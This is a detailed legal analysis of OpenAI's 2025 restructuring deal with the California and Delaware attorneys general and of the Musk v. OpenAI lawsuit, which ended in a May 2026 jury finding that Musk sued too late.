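Musk and Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director, also applied to sue in California's name as relators, but Bonta's office refused on 14 April 2025. In its refusal letter, quoted in MLex's *California AG refuses Musk requests to sue Altman, OpenAI* (2025), the office wrote that they had not shown that their suit would serve the public interest. It also wrote that it appeared that "Musk seeks the charitable assets for his own use", whereas a relator normally has no personal stake. Two months earlier, a group led by Musk had offered $97 billion for control of OpenAI. Anna Tong's *California attorney general declines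 to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2025) reports his lawyer's reply that the office had misunderstood the bid, because Musk did not want to buy OpenAI if its nonprofit structure stayed the same.

Musk's side asked Bonta's office to reconsider. In June the office answered that there was "no statutory basis for reconsideration", according to MLex's *Musk won't get do-over on California AG joining suit against OpenAI* (2025). The refusal did not clear OpenAI. The office had objected to Musk representing the state, and it continued its own review.

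OpenAI announced on 5 May 2025 that the nonprofit would keep control and, in a statement that Lawfare quotes, credited "constructive dialogue" with both offices. Jennings's office more bluntly called it "engagement and prompting". She then spent months on the new plan with outside lawyers and a financial adviser, Moelis & Company (the bank in the *Moelis* case). In September the two attorneys general wrote to OpenAI's board that deaths linked to ChatGPT were unacceptable and that OpenAI's charitable mission required it to deploy AI safely. On that view, an unsafe product could breach the nonprofit's purpose even if the corporate structure were perfect.

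### The terms

Jennings set out her conditions in a Statement of No Objection, and her announcement lists eight commitments. Bonta set out his in a contract, the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which covers nearly all of the same subjects in more detail, in 28 numbered paragraphs. He can enforce it in the San Francisco Superior Court. Jennings's announcement does not name a court or a penalty, so she would presumably have to rely on her ordinary power to sue.

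The nonprofit controls the company through a special class of shares, Class N. While the nonprofit holds them, its board alone appoints the company's directors. The board can also remove directors, though both documents use the word "sole" only for appointments. The company needs the nonprofit's written approval to sell itself, change its mission or issue more Class N shares. If the company acted without approval, the nonprofit could sue as a shareholder or replace the directors. But the nonprofit's board may give up its Class N shares, so the deal leaves open whether giving up control would be ultra vires.

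The company must have the same mission as the nonprofit, as worded in the nonprofit's current certificate. That wording is the 2020 purpose clause, so it doesn't support the argument that the 2015 commitment to open source still binds older donations. The company must also publish the OpenAI Charter as the principles it will follow. This partly addresses Encode's concern about the stop-and-assist promise, although the public still cannot enforce that promise.

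On safety and security issues, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. OpenAI had to write this rule into the company's certificate of incorporation, so the board can't change it by itself. A director who knowingly broke it would probably be disloyal under the reasoning in *Volgenau*, and the nonprofit could sue as a shareholder. On everything else, such as prices or which products to build, directors may balance the mission against profit.

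The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit and can delay or stop a model's release, even if the model meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds. A contract between the nonprofit and the company gives the committee the right to approve the company's safety decisions. The nonprofit can enforce that contract, and Bonta must receive a copy. The chair, initially Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board but can attend all its meetings. The other committee members may sit on both boards.

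The nonprofit had a year, until late October 2026, to have at least one more director besides Kolter who serves only on its board. Most of the company's directors must be independent, but the company's board decides who qualifies. Directors who sit on both boards must take annual training on their duties to the mission, provided by the company's compliance officer and outside lawyers.

The nonprofit must give Bonta 21 days' written notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission for the company, a cut in its Class N rights or a move out of California. The notice does not count until it includes all the material facts. Bonta may hire experts to study the proposal at the nonprofit's expense. He cannot veto the proposal, but three weeks would give him time to ask for an injunction before a deal closes, which is when section 124 is most useful to a challenger. Jennings is also entitled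 to advance notice of significant governance changes, though her announcement does not give a number of days.

The nonprofit gets free use of the company's research, models and staff where it reasonably needs them for its mission, and the nonprofit's board decides any disagreement. Senior managers must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter, and members of the nonprofit's Mission & Strategy Committee must be available twice a year. The company must publish a yearly report on its progress towards the mission. These duties could produce evidence for a later lawsuit, and outsiders have mostly lacked such evidence.

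Neither list sets the size of the nonprofit's stake. The nonprofit received about 26% of the company, worth $130 billion, according to CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). Microsoft received 27%, leaving about 47% for employees and other investors. Bonta relied on OpenAI's representation that the deal was financially fair or reasonable to the nonprofit. If that proved false, his promise not to object would no longer bind him, but the memorandum does not entitle the nonprofit to more shares.

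### How the deal compared with the 2024 plan

| | 2019 structure | 2024 plan | 2025 recapitalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | The nonprofit's board | The company's board | The nonprofit appoints the company's board |
| Mission and profit | Mission first | Directors balance the two | Mission alone on safety and security; directors balance the two elsewhere |
| Investors' profits | Capped | Uncapped | Uncapped |
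| Nonprofit's financial interest | Everything above the caps | Shares, at a price set by advisers | 26%, with more if the company's value grows over tenfold |
| Owner of any AGI | A subsidiary the nonprofit controls | The company | The company, under directors the nonprofit appoints |

*Not for Private Gain* objected that the nonprofit would lose legal control and that the mission might not come first. The deal largely met the first objection, but it met the second only for safety and security. The deal also has no equivalent of the power to "cancel all equity" that Altman described in 2022.

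The nonprofit may not use its control. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Robert Weissman, co-president of Public Citizen, still called that control "illusory". Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation, part of a coalition of more than 60 California nonprofits, told CalMatters that there were "a bazillion conflicts of interest". The required separation applies to only two directors, so the people supervising the company could still be mostly the people running it. This weakness in the design is not enough by itself to meet the *Oberly* test.

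The coalition wanted OpenAI to transfer its assets to an independent charity. It cited Blue Cross of California, a nonprofit health insurer that moved assets to a for-profit subsidiary in the 1990s and then gave more than $3 billion in stock to two foundations. Independence would have removed the conflicts, but without the power to appoint directors, even a well-funded charity would have had no say over how OpenAI built AGI.

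The deal did not preserve the profit caps. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI moves to complete potentially the largest theft* (2025), estimated the nonprofit's loss at more than $250 billion, although he was "reasonably happy" with the terms on control. He accepted that new investors might insist on uncapped shares but saw no reason to lift the caps on money OpenAI had already raised.

By a rough calculation, the nonprofit's new 26% stake pays more than it would have received under the profit caps only if OpenAI's total profits stay below about $370 billion. Mowshowitz cites an estimate by the columnist Matt Levine that capped investors could have taken about $272 billion in all. If OpenAI eventually paid out $1 trillion in profit, the nonprofit would have received about $728 billion under the caps, against $260 billion from a 26% stake. The calculation leaves out the nonprofit's possible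 extra shares and any investments made after Levine's estimate. Mowshowitz thought the estimate was too low even when Levine made it.

A commenter on his post replied that the restructuring should help OpenAI grow, so the nonprofit would own a smaller share of a larger company. That could be right, but supporting it requires a valuation, and Jennings's announcement does not include the figures that Moelis produced. The valuation matters legally because a bad enough bargain could be ultra vires even if the nonprofit keeps control.

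Neither attorney general required the company to hand AGI over to the nonprofit. A separate agreement with Microsoft requires an expert panel to verify any claim by OpenAI that it has reached AGI. Mowshowitz writes that OpenAI previously seemed able to declare this alone. The nonprofit influences what happens to AGI through the directors it appoints and the safety committee, so for a purpose that concerns all of humanity, its control matters more than its 26% stake.

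### What a promise not to object settles

A statement of no objection records an official's decision not to challenge a particular deal. No judge approved either agreement, and neither attorney general ruled that the recapitalisation was within the nonprofit's purpose. Bonta's promise holds only if OpenAI gave him accurate information and omitted nothing material. The memorandum applies only to its two parties and does not affect anyone's rights in other litigation, so Musk could continue his lawsuit.

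Jennings's decision may carry more weight in Delaware than a simple promise not to sue. OpenAI could rely on Walsh's remark about ratification in *Oberly* to argue that Jennings had ratified the recapitalisation on behalf of humanity. That would help only if the deal was voidable, because nobody can ratify a void act.

Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025) quotes Toberoff as saying the attorneys general "cannot sanitize OpenAI's unlawful conduct through a hastily arranged deal". "Hastily" is unfair to Jennings, who spent more than a year on her review and called it "a long and intensive negotiation". His legal point is sounder, but neither office claimed to have excused OpenAI's past conduct. Bonta's memorandum covers only the recapitalisation and "expressly reserves all rights and waives none", so Bonta can still sue over the 2019 transfer to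 the subsidiary or the 2020 change of purpose.

Under section 12596, California's attorney general has ten years after a claim arises to sue a charity or its directors, or to recover charitable property. If the claims arose when the events happened, he has until about March 2029 for the 2019 restructuring and April 2030 for the new purpose clause. The same limit covers suits against people who aid or abet certain violations, which could matter to investors and advisers. In Delaware, waiting could be riskier if the acts were voidable rather than void.

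Both attorneys general said they would keep watching OpenAI. In an April 2026 letter, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, urged them to investigate "improper and anti-competitive behavior" in Musk's campaign against the restructuring, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Calls for Investigation Into Musk by California, Delaware* (2026). OpenAI warned in the letter that Musk's lawsuit sought more than $100 billion from the nonprofit and would effectively cripple it, WKZO reported. The trial was due to begin later that month.

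## What did Musk v. OpenAI decide?

The court in Musk v. OpenAI decided that Elon Musk had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the federal court in Oakland, California, dismissed his claims on 18 May 2026 without ruling on whether OpenAI had abandoned its charitable purpose. Before that, she had ruled several times on who may sue over a charity's purpose, and the case had made public private emails and notes about what OpenAI's founders had promised each other.

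### Why Musk did not plead ultra vires

Musk filed the federal lawsuit in August 2024 and expanded his complaint that November, when Shivon Zilis and his AI company, xAI, joined him. The *Verified First Amended Complaint* (Musk and Zilis, 2024) contains 26 claims, including antitrust violations, false advertising and racketeering. The *Second Amended Complaint* (Musk, 2025) reduced the number to 21. Both versions include a claim for breach of charitable trust, but neither has a claim headed "ultra vires".

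Donors cannot use Section 124 of the Delaware Code, and Musk had stopped being a member when he left the board in February 2018. This may be why he relied on charitable trust law instead. A claim for breach of charitable trust depends on the terms of a gift, and California courts are more willing than Delaware's to let the giver enforce those terms. Musk argued that his donations had created a charitable trust and that he was its settlor, the person who sets up a trust.

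One of the remedies Musk requested was for the court to void all contracts with the defendants that were "contrary to the non-profit's charitable purposes", which is close to the old ultra vires doctrine. Section 124 would have been an obstacle if he had relied only on the nonprofit's lack of power to make those contracts.

Musk and Zilis also tried to sue on the nonprofit's behalf. They accused Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of breaching their duties to it and of self-dealing, for example through contracts with Reddit and Helion Energy, in which Altman held stakes. They argued that former members could challenge any deal that began during their membership, which for Zilis ran from March 2019 to March 2023.

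The judge ruled that past membership was not enough. She dismissed the self-dealing claim in March 2025 and the related claims for breach of fiduciary duty that May. Those claims had been the closest to an ultra vires suit because they concerned harm to the nonprofit. Most of the remaining claims concerned promises to Musk as a donor, apart from antitrust and other business claims that the judge had postponed to a later phase.

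### The injunction order of March 2025

Musk had asked the judge to stop OpenAI's restructuring until the trial. His main difficulty was that he had no gift agreement. At a hearing in February 2025, the judge asked why he had put tens of millions of dollars into OpenAI without a written contract. His lawyer, Marc Toberoff, replied that Musk and Altman's relationship had been "built on trust", according to Fortune (2025).

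The judge therefore had to look for the terms of the gift in emails. She quoted them in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025). In June 2015 Altman described his plans to Musk, including a nonprofit "for the good of the world", and Musk answered "Agree on all". In September 2017, when the founders were discussing a for-profit arm, Musk told them either to leave or to "continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit". He said he would give no more money until they had firmly committed to staying. Altman replied, "I remain enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!"

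Other evidence helped OpenAI. In August 2017, Musk responded to a proposed corporate structure by writing, "Please encourage them to go start a company." OpenAI also produced evidence that Musk himself had considered turning it into a for-profit. The judge found the emails "highly suggestive" but called his chance of winning a "toss-up", which was not enough for an injunction.

Musk's September 2017 email is the closest he came to setting a condition on his gifts, but he sent it after giving most of the money. According to the list of payments in his complaint, he had already given about $34 million of a total of $44.6 million, and most of the rest came in monthly payments of $290,000. The judge later put the total at about $38 million. For the earlier gifts, Musk had to rely on OpenAI's founding documents and on more general exchanges about the public good.

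Federal courts in California can also grant an injunction when a case raises "serious questions" and the hardship falls much more heavily on one side. The judge reasoned that everything else in this test depended on whether a trust existed, even though a toss-up on that point sounds like a serious question.

If one did, she thought the rest of the test would favour Musk. Stopping a breach would be in the public interest and would not be unfair to Altman and Brockman, who had made "foundational commitments" not to use OpenAI to enrich themselves. She also agreed that using the public's money to fund a nonprofit's conversion into a for-profit causes irreparable harm, although she noted that Musk's own bid for OpenAI's assets weakened his argument on this point.

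The judge looked to the certificate of incorporation to determine what the trust's purposes would be. She quoted its commitments to public benefit and open source and its ban on private gain, and accepted that an injunction would benefit the public if a for-profit structure put any of these at risk. Her reasoning resembles the *Oberly* test for ultra vires acts, though she did not cite the case. She quoted the 2015 purpose clause and did not mention the 2020 amendment, so the order does not help settle which version governs.

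In a footnote to her order on the preliminary injunction, the judge accepted for the purposes of the motion that Musk could sue as a settlor, though one commentator quoted in *A different take on the Musk v OpenAI preliminary injunction* took the order to mean that his standing was uncertain. It was uncertain whether he had created a trust at all, and Fortune (2025) reported that the entire case would depend on the answer. The judge offered to hold an early trial on the trust claim in autumn 2025, but it did not start until spring 2026.

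### The ruling that sent the case to trial

In May 2025 the judge narrowed the case further, holding in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motions to Dismiss* (Gonzalez Rogers, 2025) that the emails did not amount to an express contract. She let Musk argue that the parties' conduct had created an implied one. When she made him choose between claims in October, he dropped that one in favour of unjust enrichment, which means keeping a benefit at someone else's expense without a good reason.

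OpenAI's *Notice of Motion and Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025) then asked her to decide the four remaining first-phase claims against it without a trial: breach of charitable trust, unjust enrichment, fraud and constructive fraud (a breach of a relationship of trust that misleads someone). On the trust claim, OpenAI argued that a donor had no standing to enforce a trust and that Musk had not given his money for a specific enough purpose.

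The judge denied the motion on 15 January 2026 in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). She began with *Holt*, in which Justice Traynor had mentioned in passing that donors who direct how a charity uses their gifts have an interest in the trust. She also relied on *L.B. Research*, a 2005 California case in which the court let a donor sue after UCLA failed to appoint a qualified person to the chair in cardiothoracic surgery that the donor had endowed. Finally, she cited the Third Restatement of Trusts, an influential summary of American trust law, which lists the settlor among those who can enforce a charitable trust.

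OpenAI also argued that Musk had given up any interest in his donations before OpenAI received them. He had made the early ones through another charity, YC.org, while OpenAI was waiting for its tax exemption. He made later ones through donor-advised funds, which legally own the money paid into them and let the donor only advise on where it goes. The judge answered that OpenAI's rule would "significantly reduce the enforcement of a large swath of charitable trusts", according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (2026). That is a good practical reason for rejecting the argument, but OpenAI was right that Musk no longer owned the money when it reached the nonprofit.

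The judge thought the evidence about purpose was unclear but sufficient for a trial. Musk claimed to have given his gifts on the terms that OpenAI would be open source and would remain a nonprofit. The second term is ambiguous because the OpenAI nonprofit still exists and is still a charity. Musk needed it to mean that OpenAI would not move its work into a business.

The most damaging evidence against OpenAI came from Brockman's private notes. In November 2017, when he and Altman were assuring Musk that they wanted to keep the nonprofit, Brockman wrote that he did not want to say they were committed to it. He added that "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie" ("b-corp" is a common term for a for-profit company with a social purpose). He also wrote that "it'd be wrong to steal the non-profit from him", and days later that "it would be nice to be making the billions".

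The notes are better evidence of Brockman's intentions than of the terms of Musk's gifts. They would have been most useful for the fraud claim, but by late April 2026 Musk's case had narrowed to breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment (Fortune, 2026).

Microsoft also had to stand trial for allegedly helping OpenAI breach its duties to Musk. In March 2018, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wondered whether OpenAI's big donors knew about its commercial plans. He could not imagine that they had paid for an open project so that OpenAI could "go build a closed, for profit thing on its back".

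None of this was a finding that OpenAI had done anything wrong. A judge deciding whether a case needs a trial has to read the evidence in the way most favourable to the side that wants one.

### The remedies Musk wanted

Musk sought about $150 billion and the unwinding of the 2025 recapitalisation, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). He also wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman from their positions. OpenAI denied any wrongdoing. About two weeks before the trial, it complained that Musk's proposals were a last-minute "legal ambush".

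OpenAI had a point about the removals, because Musk had not mentioned removing anyone in the trust claim of his May 2025 complaint. But he had asked the court in that claim to void contracts and to place the defendants' gains in a trust, so OpenAI had known for almost a year that he might try to undo its deals. Unwinding the recapitalisation would also have undone a structure that the attorneys general of Delaware and California had agreed not to oppose.

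The judge planned to hold the trial in two parts. A jury would first give an advisory verdict, which she could accept or reject, on whether the defendants were liable. She would then decide the remedies herself.

### What Musk knew

The trial lasted three weeks. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reports that the founders had disagreed over whether Musk would have "unilateral control" of any for-profit company created to fund the nonprofit. When Musk left the board in February 2018, he wrote that he would keep paying the rent and would support the nonprofit "in spirit".

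Musk's lawyers argued that Altman and Brockman had set up the for-profit within months of Musk's departure and then made deals with Microsoft that stripped the nonprofit of meaningful resources. They pointed out that Brockman now had a stake worth $30 billion. Altman had stakes worth more than $1.65 billion in companies such as Helion Energy and the chipmaker Cerebras, which had since signed multibillion-dollar deals with OpenAI.

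The co-founders answered that Musk had known about the plans all along, Bennett and Holmes report in *Jury throws out Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*. The documents described in the January ruling strongly support this. Altman sent Musk draft terms for the new subsidiary in August 2018 and a draft of the public announcement in March 2019. Musk replied to neither, but when the news came out he asked Altman to make clear that Musk had no financial interest in the for-profit. In September 2020, after reports that Microsoft had an exclusive licence to GPT-3, Musk wrote publicly that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft".

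Musk did not know everything, though. The draft announcement implied that investors should never expect a profit, but the cap on profits was more than $250 billion. The judge found no evidence that Altman had told him the size of the cap. There was also no evidence that Musk knew the nonprofit had moved "substantially all" of its intellectual property and other assets into the subsidiary.

### Why he lost

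Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust. He filed his complaint on 5 August 2024, so the period reached back to 5 August 2021. OpenAI argued that any harm happened before 2021, according to The American Bazaar. Musk argued for a later starting point, blaming Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023 for the removal of the profit caps.

The judge had twice refused to throw the case out for being filed too late. In May 2025 she reasoned that Altman's 2019 disclosure had concerned the new for-profit, not the nonprofit at the centre of the alleged fraud. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* explains that she refused again before the trial because Musk's version of events put his claims within the three-year limit. The jury had to decide whose timeline was right.

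The nine jurors deliberated for two hours and unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. The judge adopted their verdict as the court's own the same day and dismissed Musk's claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The German broadcaster DW quotes her as saying that there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's finding and that she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot". Microsoft won on the same ground.

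The finding is easy to understand because Musk's public comment about Microsoft, made eleven months before August 2021, was very close to what he later alleged in court. The timing defence is weaker against a complaint about the 2024 plan, since OpenAI proposed that plan only after he had sued. But the trial was mostly about older promises and when OpenAI had broken them.

Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. An appeal would be difficult because appeals courts rarely overturn findings of fact, and the judge had adopted this one. In Syracuse University College of Law's *He Took Too Long*, the law professor Shubha Ghosh said successful challenges to this kind of finding are very rare. Musk would have a better chance if he could show a legal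 error, such as in how the judge told the jury to apply the time limit. Even then, the most likely result would be another trial, not a ruling that OpenAI had broken a trust.

### What the court left undecided

Because Musk sued too late, the court did not decide whether his donations had created a charitable trust, whether the terms of such a trust required open source or nonprofit status, or whether OpenAI had broken those terms. The law academics Murray and Andhov list among the open questions in *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* (2026) whether OpenAI strayed from its founding mission and whether Altman and Brockman enriched themselves at the charity's expense.

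The jury found only that Musk had sued too late, but both sides exaggerated the result. Musk complained that he had lost on a "calendar technicality", yet insisted there was "no question" that Altman and Brockman had stolen a charity. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, said the jurors had found that Musk's accounts were "stories, not facts".

A complete victory for OpenAI on the trust claim would not have shown that it had acted within its powers, because the nonprofit would have had to follow its certificate even if a jury had decided that Musk gave his money without conditions. Nobody at the trial asked the court to decide whether the 2019 subsidiary or the 2025 recapitalisation threatened the purpose stated in the certificate.

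The three-year limit also applied to Musk's own claims. Neither attorney general was a party at the trial, and California's attorney general has ten years to bring a claim of this kind. If California's attorney general sued over the 2019 transfer of the nonprofit's assets, a court would have to decide separately whether he had sued in time, and OpenAI could not defeat his claim by showing what Musk knew in 2020.
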